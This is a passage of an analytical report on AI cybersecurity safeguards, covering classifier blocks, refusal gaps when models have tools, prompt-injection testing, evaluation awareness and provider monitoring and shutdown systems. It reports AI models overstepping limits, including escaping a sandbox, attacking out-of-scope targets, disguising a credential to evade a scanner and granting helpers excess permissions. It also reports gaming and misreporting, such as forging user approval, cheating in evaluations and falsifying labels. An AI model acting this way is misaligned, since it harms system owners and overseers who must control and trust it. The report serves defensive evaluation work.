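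Moonshot's method also affects everyone equally. Anthropic can restore blocked abilities for a hospital's security team because the abilities are still in the model. Defenders who download Kimi K3.1 Pro get the reduced version and can't apply for a fuller one. But they don't need anyone's approval, don't have to share data with the developer, and won't lose access in the middle of an investigation.

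### What blocks cost defenders

When attackers are rare, most blocked requests come from legitimate users, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocks are mistakes.

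If the provider improves the classifier so that it wrongly blocks only 2% of legitimate requests but catches as many attacks as before, total blocks fall from 5,094 to 2,097, or by about 59%. A drop like the one Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 is therefore compatible with unchanged protection, but it isn't evidence of it. If the classifier began to miss half of the attacks, total blocks would fall by only about 1%, too little to notice in the count. Only tests with known attacks can show whether protection has changed.

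Although these numbers are invented, the complaints are real. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security applications wrote that most prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. When the developer applied to Anthropic for an exemption, the company referred the request back to Cursor, where the developer found no way to apply. Cursor replied that it was working on this and would start with its Enterprise customers. Anthropic's programme now accepts applications for its lower two tiers through participating outside platforms.

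*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post by a practitioner who ran into new restrictions in April, describes how much faster a red team can work when agents do its research and write its test code. A block therefore deprives testers of speed that real attackers may already have. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interventions by its safeguards. These are individual accounts from people with a reason to be annoyed, and they don't establish how common the problem is.

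Wrongly blocking a request probably does the most harm during incident response. Investigators have to study malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, and that material looks like an attack. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classed incident response and malware analysis as benign. The current programme page lists both under Defense Access. It doesn't say that everyone else is barred from this work, but an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the classifiers might interrupt ordinary users' malware analysis.

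A company that discovers a break-in on Friday evening can't comfortably wait two days for approval, so it needs to apply beforehand. Anthropic warns that even approved members may meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. An incident team that depends on one model should therefore have a substitute ready, perhaps an open-weight model on its own machines.

Other defenders can't qualify, or can't qualify for the access they need. Individuals can't get Red Team Access. A consultant with Defense Access may work on their own systems but needs separate approval to serve clients. In early October, Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing products that are built for defensive work and don't let the customer direct the model. It has since begun to accept them, but it still doesn't accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

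In the October version of its rules, Anthropic also explained why it might refuse an organisation access. It considers the nature of the work, how difficult the applicant is to verify, and whether somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but they mean that a competent defender can be refused because of the country it operates in.

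Members also give up some privacy. The programme requires data retention unless an organisation has an exemption, and by default people may review what the automated systems flag. Incident logs often contain private information about customers and staff, so a security team may need legal advice before sending them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, but that option isn't generally available yet.

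Being denied access to restricted models matters more as those models improve. Pogorelec describes an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Because the flaws were already public, the test doesn't measure how many unknown flaws a defender without access would miss, but it gives some idea of what that defender is denied.

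### How Anthropic has replied

Anthropic says it meant to start strictly. The company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for the first Mythos model, and it released a public version less than three months later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and would improve the safeguards over time. In September it said that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and in November it reported a further drop for Fable 5.2. The two figures cover different groups and measures, so multiplying them would be a mistake, but both are decreases.

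A second approach is to offer the strong model inside a narrower product. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review. Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the verification programme. The product limits what users can ask for, so Anthropic has less need to vet each person. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out an earlier version of this offer in August, along with $35 million in credits. In October Anthropic (2026) added free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure.

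These offers are useful for finding and fixing flaws in code. They are less useful to a small company during a break-in, or to an independent tester who has a client's written consent. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier work with selected partners uncovered many vulnerabilities but hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### What customers still can't find out

The documents explain how to apply for fewer restrictions much better than they explain who decides. A customer's administrator can assign an approved tier to staff, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme page doesn't identify who at Anthropic can approve an exception or change the safety margin. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the page doesn't describe an appeal. It also doesn't explain whether the US government can veto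 a Specialized application or only advises on it.

Some users may also not be told when a request is rerouted to a weaker model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the June release, users of Fable 5 see a message when the weaker model answers. The switch is automatic in most Claude applications, but companies that connect through the API have to configure the fallback themselves. If the shop buys a scanning tool from such a company, that company may decide whether the shop's engineer is told about a switch. Anthropic's product page includes no instruction to pass the notice on.

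An engineer needs to know which model produced an answer, because "no flaws found" is weaker evidence when it comes from a weaker model. According to paddo, many users believed in July that Fable 5 had become worse after Anthropic restored access to it. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to work out that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users could have seen this immediately if a log had named the model behind each answer.

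Anthropic also gives percentages without a baseline rate, so a 60% fall in blocks could leave a typical security engineer facing one a month or several an hour. The announcement doesn't separate wrongly blocked requests from rightly blocked ones. The product page gives cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2, the version most customers can use.

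## What controlled tests show

In a controlled test, researchers give a model a prepared task in an artificial environment and count what it does. They can change one condition at a time, which is hard with live customers. Several teams have given a model the same harmful request twice, once in an ordinary chat and once with tools available. If safety training worked equally well for words and actions, a model that refused in the chat would also refuse when it had tools.

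### Whether a refusal in chat carries over to tools

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may not refuse it when it has tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a 2024 set of test tasks. In chat, the models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the relevant tools and told the models to act, the refusal rate fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 94% of requests to refusing 10%, while Gemma-4-12B still refused 78%.

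The researchers made the changes in stages to see which one mattered. Telling a model that it was an agent, without giving it tools, made little difference. Showing it the tools lowered refusals by 6 to 39 points, even though the prompt asked for a conversational reply. An explicit instruction to act lowered them further. Measurements inside the models showed that they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools available, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before a model refused it.

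Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law for five open-weight models. They counted how many of the harmful requests each model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. A safety reminder in the standing instructions lowered the share in all five models, but Qwen3-14B still made an unsafe call for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

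Neither study fully isolates the effect of tools. Gupta and colleagues named particular tools in the tool versions of their prompts, so the wording changed along with the tools. Rodríguez and colleagues judged chat replies with a second model but checked for tool calls with software. Both teams tested models without a provider's classifiers or a customer's access limits.

Looking for a cause, Gupta and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed much of the legitimate tool use or garbled the output, so providers can't yet fix the problem this way.

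Commercial models have shown the same gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran 17,420 trials on six leading models of early 2026, using simulated tools and, in most trials, requests designed to talk the model into misbehaving. They looked for runs in which the model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its closing message, so that someone reading only that message would miss the attempt. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

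The study also shows how a safety score can mislead. A model that seldom acts will score well on a test like this but be of little use to a customer who needs an agent. Under neutral instructions, Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden call in 80% of its runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. In runs where a model did use a tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

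Cartagena and Teixeira tested models through their providers' programming interfaces and, in some runs, added software that blocked forbidden calls. The software didn't detectably reduce the models' attempts to make these calls, although the study could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 points. It did reduce how often personal data appeared in the replies, by 6 to 31 points under neutral instructions. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security, but then requested four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether it could have them. The controls blocked the request. Without them, Claude would have received the credentials.

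Training a model on text can still improve its actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls in its tests came with a written refusal in the same turn. The researchers then trained models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. Afterwards, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20 percentage points in one model and by 55 and 62 points in two others. This was a small pilot, and the method didn't work reliably on every model. A provider therefore has to test a model's actions directly to find out whether refusal training has improved them.

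None of these four studies tested the models that companies now sell for security work. The closest they came to security work was Cartagena and Teixeira's trials on infrastructure management. Under neutral instructions, the six models avoided forbidden tool calls in an average of only 21% of the infrastructure runs.

### What OpenAI's models did when they should have stopped

Most results for newer models come from their providers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the agent when it must ask the user before acting.

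| Unwanted outcome | Sol alone | Sol with policy | Astra alone | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The "alone" columns show results for the model without the policy. The other columns show results with the policy, which users get by default, but not with every safeguard in the finished product. Some rows are higher than the overall rate, presumably because each kind of outcome has its own set of tasks.

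The policy cut Sol's unwanted outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra's. OpenAI gives no sample sizes with these rates, so Astra's drop from 3.4% to 3.0% could easily be due to chance. The policy also worked much better against purchases than against data leaks. A purchase is an obvious point at which to ask for approval, while disclosing data may look like part of the job. A company mainly worried about leaks would therefore do better to restrict which data Astra can reach than to rely on the policy.

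The confirmation policy is text in the model's prompt, so the model can fail to follow it. OpenAI also tested what models do after software blocks an action. In one test, automatic review denied a request and told the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Astra never tried to get around the denial, while Sol did in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command.

In the other test, the agent had run into a barrier in its environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Both tests were run at maximum reasoning effort and without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI wrote both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra couldn't have been trained on them.

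The wording may explain part of the gap between the two tests, though the tasks also differed. Automatic review came with an explanation and ruled out similar attempts, while an error message may look like a fault that a diligent worker should get round. This matters to anyone who runs a server, because the results give some reason to worry that the shop's agent will try another route if it receives a bare "access denied" from the supplier's machine.

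OpenAI also tested whether models stay within scope by giving them extremely hard security exercises and planting an easier target outside the permitted area. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement gives Sol's rate as 48%. Reasoning effort may explain the difference, which is a good reason to publish the setting along with the rate. Both figures describe Sol without its production safeguards, so neither estimates how often a customer's agent would attack a target outside its scope.

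### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

Hidden instructions are harder to resist than direct ones. OpenAI tests both with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks through chat, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. For hidden instructions in outside content, OpenAI's figures put the failure rate at 0.21% with Astra, down from 3.77%. These appear to be tests of the model itself, and training against the same attacker may have inflated the result.

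Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested Astra and Sol with 1,810 attacks selected from its early 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards were enabled, so this result is closer to how the finished product would perform than the workplace tests are.

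A rate for 15 attempts can't stand beside a rate for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For Astra, this equals 0.085 when *n* is 15, so

*p* = 1 − 0.915^(1/15) ≈ 0.0059, or about 0.59% per attempt.

The same calculation gives about 2.1% for Sol. If those rates held for 100 independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once about 45% of the time against Astra and 88% against Sol.

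But the attempts may not be independent, because some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, every attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and none would succeed in the rest, so the success rate would be 8.5% whether an attacker made one attempt or 100. If scenarios differ in difficulty but the attacks don't improve, the average success rate per attempt is at least 0.59%, and the chance of success in 100 attempts is at most 45%.

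Real attackers can also learn from their failures, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed, and a fixed collection of attacks doesn't measure this. However, a malicious email that fools a model once would probably fool it again in many similar inboxes, and one that fails might fail nearly everywhere, so sending the same email to a thousand users of that model doesn't amount to a thousand independent attempts.

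The 0.09% attack success rate in Anthropic's commissioned evaluation and Astra's 8.5% are based on different attacks, counted in different ways, so they don't show that Claude is about a hundred times safer.

Hidden instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI let its models find a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke misbehaviour, so Sol's rate applies to a deliberately difficult case.

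### How well Anthropic's classifiers held up

Most of OpenAI's tests measured a model with some safeguards removed. For cyber misuse, Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers running. The September card reports that the classifiers reached the top of the scale on a set of prohibited and high-risk requests. This is a good result, but the test can't show whether the next version is better because the score can't go any higher.

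A classifier that blocked every request would get the same score, so Anthropic also measured unnecessary blocks. It sampled security-related traffic from older Claude models and used a language model to select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. The result depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive.

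A fixed set of requests also can't adapt when the classifier blocks something, so Anthropic built an automated attacker from a model without refusal training. The attacker could call the protected model up to 400 times per task, see which requests the safeguards blocked, and try again from an earlier point. Software then checked whether the attack had achieved its goal. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

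Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on.

| Tester | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 scenarios with known flaws | No working exploits |
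| Gray Swan, chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information for two dual-use questions |

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had given only help that its policy allows. In four cases, however, the testers still got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical parts, and it matters little to the owner of an attacked system which model wrote which part. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. That may be true, but testing it would require giving testers the same time with only the weaker model and comparing the results.

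Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and gives an attacker a large advantage. This doesn't rule out other jailbreaks, and the company doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfect. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July, its new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers one known method and doesn't predict how the classifier will do against unreported methods.

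Anthropic reports that in tests of the model alone, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with legitimate security work. The coding test has only 61 harmful requests, so one extra failure changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. In ordinary conversations, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The standing instructions used on Anthropic's website improved how it handled these requests.

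Prompt-injection tests need to include the weaker model that takes over when Fable's classifiers block a request, because testing the main model alone would miss attacks that work only on the fallback. The September results may not apply to Fable 5.2, which blocks far fewer security requests.

### Cheating in outside tests

Anthropic and OpenAI choose different tests and settings, so readers can seldom compare their figures. Outside testers can look for the same behaviour, such as cheating, across many tests. Cheating means completing a task in an unintended or unauthorised way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Some of it was directly relevant to security work. According to CyberScoop, models attacked unrelated systems or gave themselves more privileges there. When a user challenged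 them, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

The institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods cause the cheating. If they are right, buyers can't assume that a more capable model is more or less likely to stay within scope. Even at a constant rate, cheating could do more damage as models become able to break into more systems.

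### What a result of zero means

Several of these tests ended with no failures. The formula for repeated attempts also gives an upper limit on the true failure rate in such cases. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of roughly 3/*n*. With any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

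Both results are zero, but the upper limit is about 0.6% with 500 clean runs and about 12% with Gray Swan's 24 code scenarios. Readers therefore need the number of runs to interpret a provider's published "0%".

The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble the tests, and a small change in the task can greatly change the result. Astra never attacked OpenAI's planted target. But the UK institute tested the model in a fully simulated environment, on hard security exercises where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by mistake, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). OpenAI published both results in the same card, and it warns that finding no attacks in its own test provides limited evidence about other tasks.

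The attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs when the institute's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. This is good evidence for writing a detailed scope that includes what the agent may not touch, but the remaining attacks are evidence that an instruction alone isn't enough. Astra often asked the simulated user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An approval step in the harness would have held those actions until a person replied.

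A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, evaluated a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In one exercise, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way about how the model behaves.

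A result of zero failures is weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the runs as tests. Suppose a model completes 500 runs without a failure but recognises half of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 250 runs provide evidence about its behaviour when it thinks the work is real, so the upper limit on its failure rate in such work rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. If it recognised every run, the test would provide no direct evidence about that behaviour.

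Awareness can also distort a result in the opposite direction. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra often considered that its environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it knew that no real system was at risk, the 12% overstates the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It also noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of scope, so a model's belief that its environment is fake offers little protection to real systems.

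Testers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning. However, OpenAI found that Astra could control its reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

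This problem affects some safeguards much more than others. Whether a model refuses a request or waits for approval can depend on what it believes about its situation. A firewall that blocks every address except the shop's own server will block the request to the supplier both in a test and in real work. An engineer can check the firewall by sending a request from the agent's environment, without guessing what the model believes.

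## What records from ordinary use show

Real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, and it includes situations that testers did not think to build. Providers monitor records of this work for misbehaviour. Anthropic's and OpenAI's most detailed findings come from use inside the companies, so they are weaker evidence about customers' security work.

### From a logged action to a decision to stop

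A filter can block a single message before anyone reads it. Monitoring usually happens later and examines a whole series of actions, because a series can be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a long-running model that the company used internally. The model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It explained this to the user and in its reasoning. The scanner checked only for a recognisable credential, but anyone who read the session from the start would have understood what the model was doing.

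OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps in the company's internal monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If they find a possible problem, more powerful and expensive models check the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before the human response.

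Pausing when in doubt is a sensible rule, because staff who had to prove harm first would often act too late. But the rule works only if someone notices the alert, and during an incident in July 2026 some alerts went unnoticed.

Even a fast alert can come after the first effect. In the web-server example, the stray request to the supplier is over in about a second. Monitoring can't prevent that request, but it can stop the agent before it sends a hundred more, and it gives the shop a reason to call the supplier.

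Some effects also spread before anyone can reverse them. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a public benchmark task only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. An alert during that hour could have prevented the publication.

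### What the published times cover

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors all customer work in which the model uses tools, with a system that parallels its internal one. Customers cannot tell from this how quickly anyone would respond. The 30-minute and 35-second figures that OpenAI has published apply to its internal work.

| Figure | When the clock starts | Where it applies | Kind of figure |
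|---|---|---|---|
| Alert within 30 minutes | When monitoring surfaces the activity | Internal work | Goal |
| Pause unless staff clear the alert within 30 minutes | When staff receive the alert | Internal work | Rule for staff |
| Model output stops within 35 seconds | At the decision to stop the job | Research systems | Stated maximum |
| Monitoring of all work with tools | No time given | Customers' use of Astra | Coverage |

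The 35 seconds come from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how it works. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the check relies on temporarily stored permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

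If every step took its full allowance, an internal job would stop about an hour after monitoring first flagged it, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the wait. The monitoring system can also pause a job directly when the risk is serious enough, which avoids most of the delay. Either way, Control Room cuts off the model's output, so a program the agent has already started may keep running.

凤凰网 reports that customer services have their own shutdown arrangements, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats research, internal use and customer use separately. Customers therefore shouldn't assume that OpenAI would stop a misbehaving agent in their network within 35 seconds.

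Who receives the alert also matters. In OpenAI's system for its long-running model, the monitor pauses the session and prompts the user to review it. This works well when an agent has overstepped, because the user knows what they authorised. It offers no protection when the user is the attacker, so in that case the provider's staff have to respond.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring on this scale added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run models for the monitored research work, though the increase varied widely between jobs.

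### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

Anthropic checks records of its internal traffic using what it calls offline monitoring, which doesn't block anything as it happens. Its September system card reports that this monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In fewer than 0.001%, the model planned to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off. The card's detailed account of these cases calls the model Fable 5.1, which is the same model.

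In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model satisfied the check with a made-up quotation of the user approving it. In another, a user had typed only "post". The model told a second agent that the user had personally written a code review and wanted it published under their name. Automatic review blocked that command. It also blocked an attempt to reword a routine command so that a malfunctioning security check wouldn't recognise it.

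Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no goal of its own. That is somewhat reassuring about its motives, but a forged approval is still dangerous. An approval step should accept consent only through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a button in the harness.

The 0.01% is also easy to misread. A completion is usually one reply by the model, and an agent produces one at every step of its loop, so a long session may contain hundreds. Suppose that each session has 200 completions and that no session has more than one bad one. A rate of 0.01% of completions would then affect

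200 × 0.0001 = 0.02, or 2% of sessions.

If the bad completions were concentrated in a few sessions, the share would be much smaller. Anthropic's count also combines employees' work with transcripts of evaluations, so it doesn't measure ordinary use alone.

"Fewer than 0.01%" is an upper limit, so it is a poor way to compare models. Anthropic gave the same limit for Opus 5 and called that model's rate comparable to Mythos 5's. The company thinks the 5.1 model's rate is probably below Mythos 5's, but the rates of three models under the same limit could still differ tenfold.

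The rate also counts only what the monitoring recognised. Anthropic reports no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception, which means that its monitoring didn't detect any. Incidents can be recorded without anyone noticing them. In outside testing, one of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox during an evaluation. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same.

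### What OpenAI's simulation counted

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 past internal tasks to estimate how the model would behave in employees' coding work. Each task had involved at least one tool call. OpenAI removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and its predecessor, Sol, each produce a new one, while a language model simulated the tools' replies. OpenAI's monitor then graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

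Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). OpenAI therefore reports about 53% fewer serious flags for Astra. With counts this size, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Less serious flags (level 1 or 2) were much more common. Astra received one on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. Low-severity behaviour includes overstating confidence or success, which can matter a great deal in security work if an agent wrongly reports that it has fixed a flaw.

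The improvement wasn't uniform either, as the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret key in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

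OpenAI tested how realistic the simulation was by showing a judging model a real record and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time; a perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Because this awareness could have made Astra's results look better, OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

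This is better evidence than most laboratory tests provide, because the tasks came from real work. But the simulation replaced only the last turn of each conversation, so it would miss misconduct that builds up over several turns. OpenAI regards the result mainly as a guide to risk inside the company, since customers use the model differently. The monitor also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives accurately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

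Comparing Anthropic's 0.01% with OpenAI's 0.063% doesn't show which company's models behave better, because Anthropic counted completions, OpenAI counted tasks, and each company used its own monitor and its own definition of bad behaviour.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real harm is rare, as does a classifier that blocks requests. Suppose customers run one million sessions and ten are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others would flag nine harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

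| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless sessions (999,990) | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real, so staff would have to open about 112 sessions for each harmful one they found. If all the sessions took place in one day, staff would get about 42 alerts an hour. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would keep more than ten people busy around the clock.

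A perfect detection rate would add only one real alert. Reducing the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would help the staff more, because it would leave about 100 false alerts alongside the nine real ones.

Providers can also add a second reviewer to check the alerts raised by the first. If the second reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones, about ten false alerts and between eight and nine real ones reach staff, so nearly half of the alerts they open are real. However, the system then detects 85.5% of harmful sessions instead of 90%. This is a good reason to use layers like OpenAI's, provided that the later layers can tell apart cases that confuse the earlier ones.

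These numbers are invented, but OpenAI has a real example of the problem. Level 4 on its severity scale is for conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Every Level 4 alert so far has been a false alarm or has come from an artificial test of the monitor.

The one harmful session that the monitor misses is harder to study because it raises no alert. If auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions from the nearly one million without alerts, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Auditors would therefore learn very little from a clean audit about how many rare harms the monitor misses.

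Planted cases are more informative. If testers insert 100 simulated attacks and the monitor catches 90, they have a usable estimate of its detection rate for attacks of that kind. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-team attempts to defeat the monitoring. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presented monitoring as one method alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, which is reasonable because each would miss a lot alone.

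OpenAI had already tried a version of this with its long-running model. Before restoring internal access to the model, the company added new safeguards and replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one case they missed, the model had logged in to other machines in its owner's area and tried, without success, to log in to other employees' machines, for no good reason. That may be minor inside one company, but if the shop's agent did the same, it would be trying to log in to the supplier's server.

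Some behaviour is hard to judge even with a complete record. An agent that doesn't report a vulnerability may have overlooked it or deliberately left it out, and its actions could look the same in both cases. A provider also sees only what passes through its model. The provider can read the command that starts a program and any result that comes back, but it may never learn what else the program did on the customer's network.

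### Whether people still read approval requests

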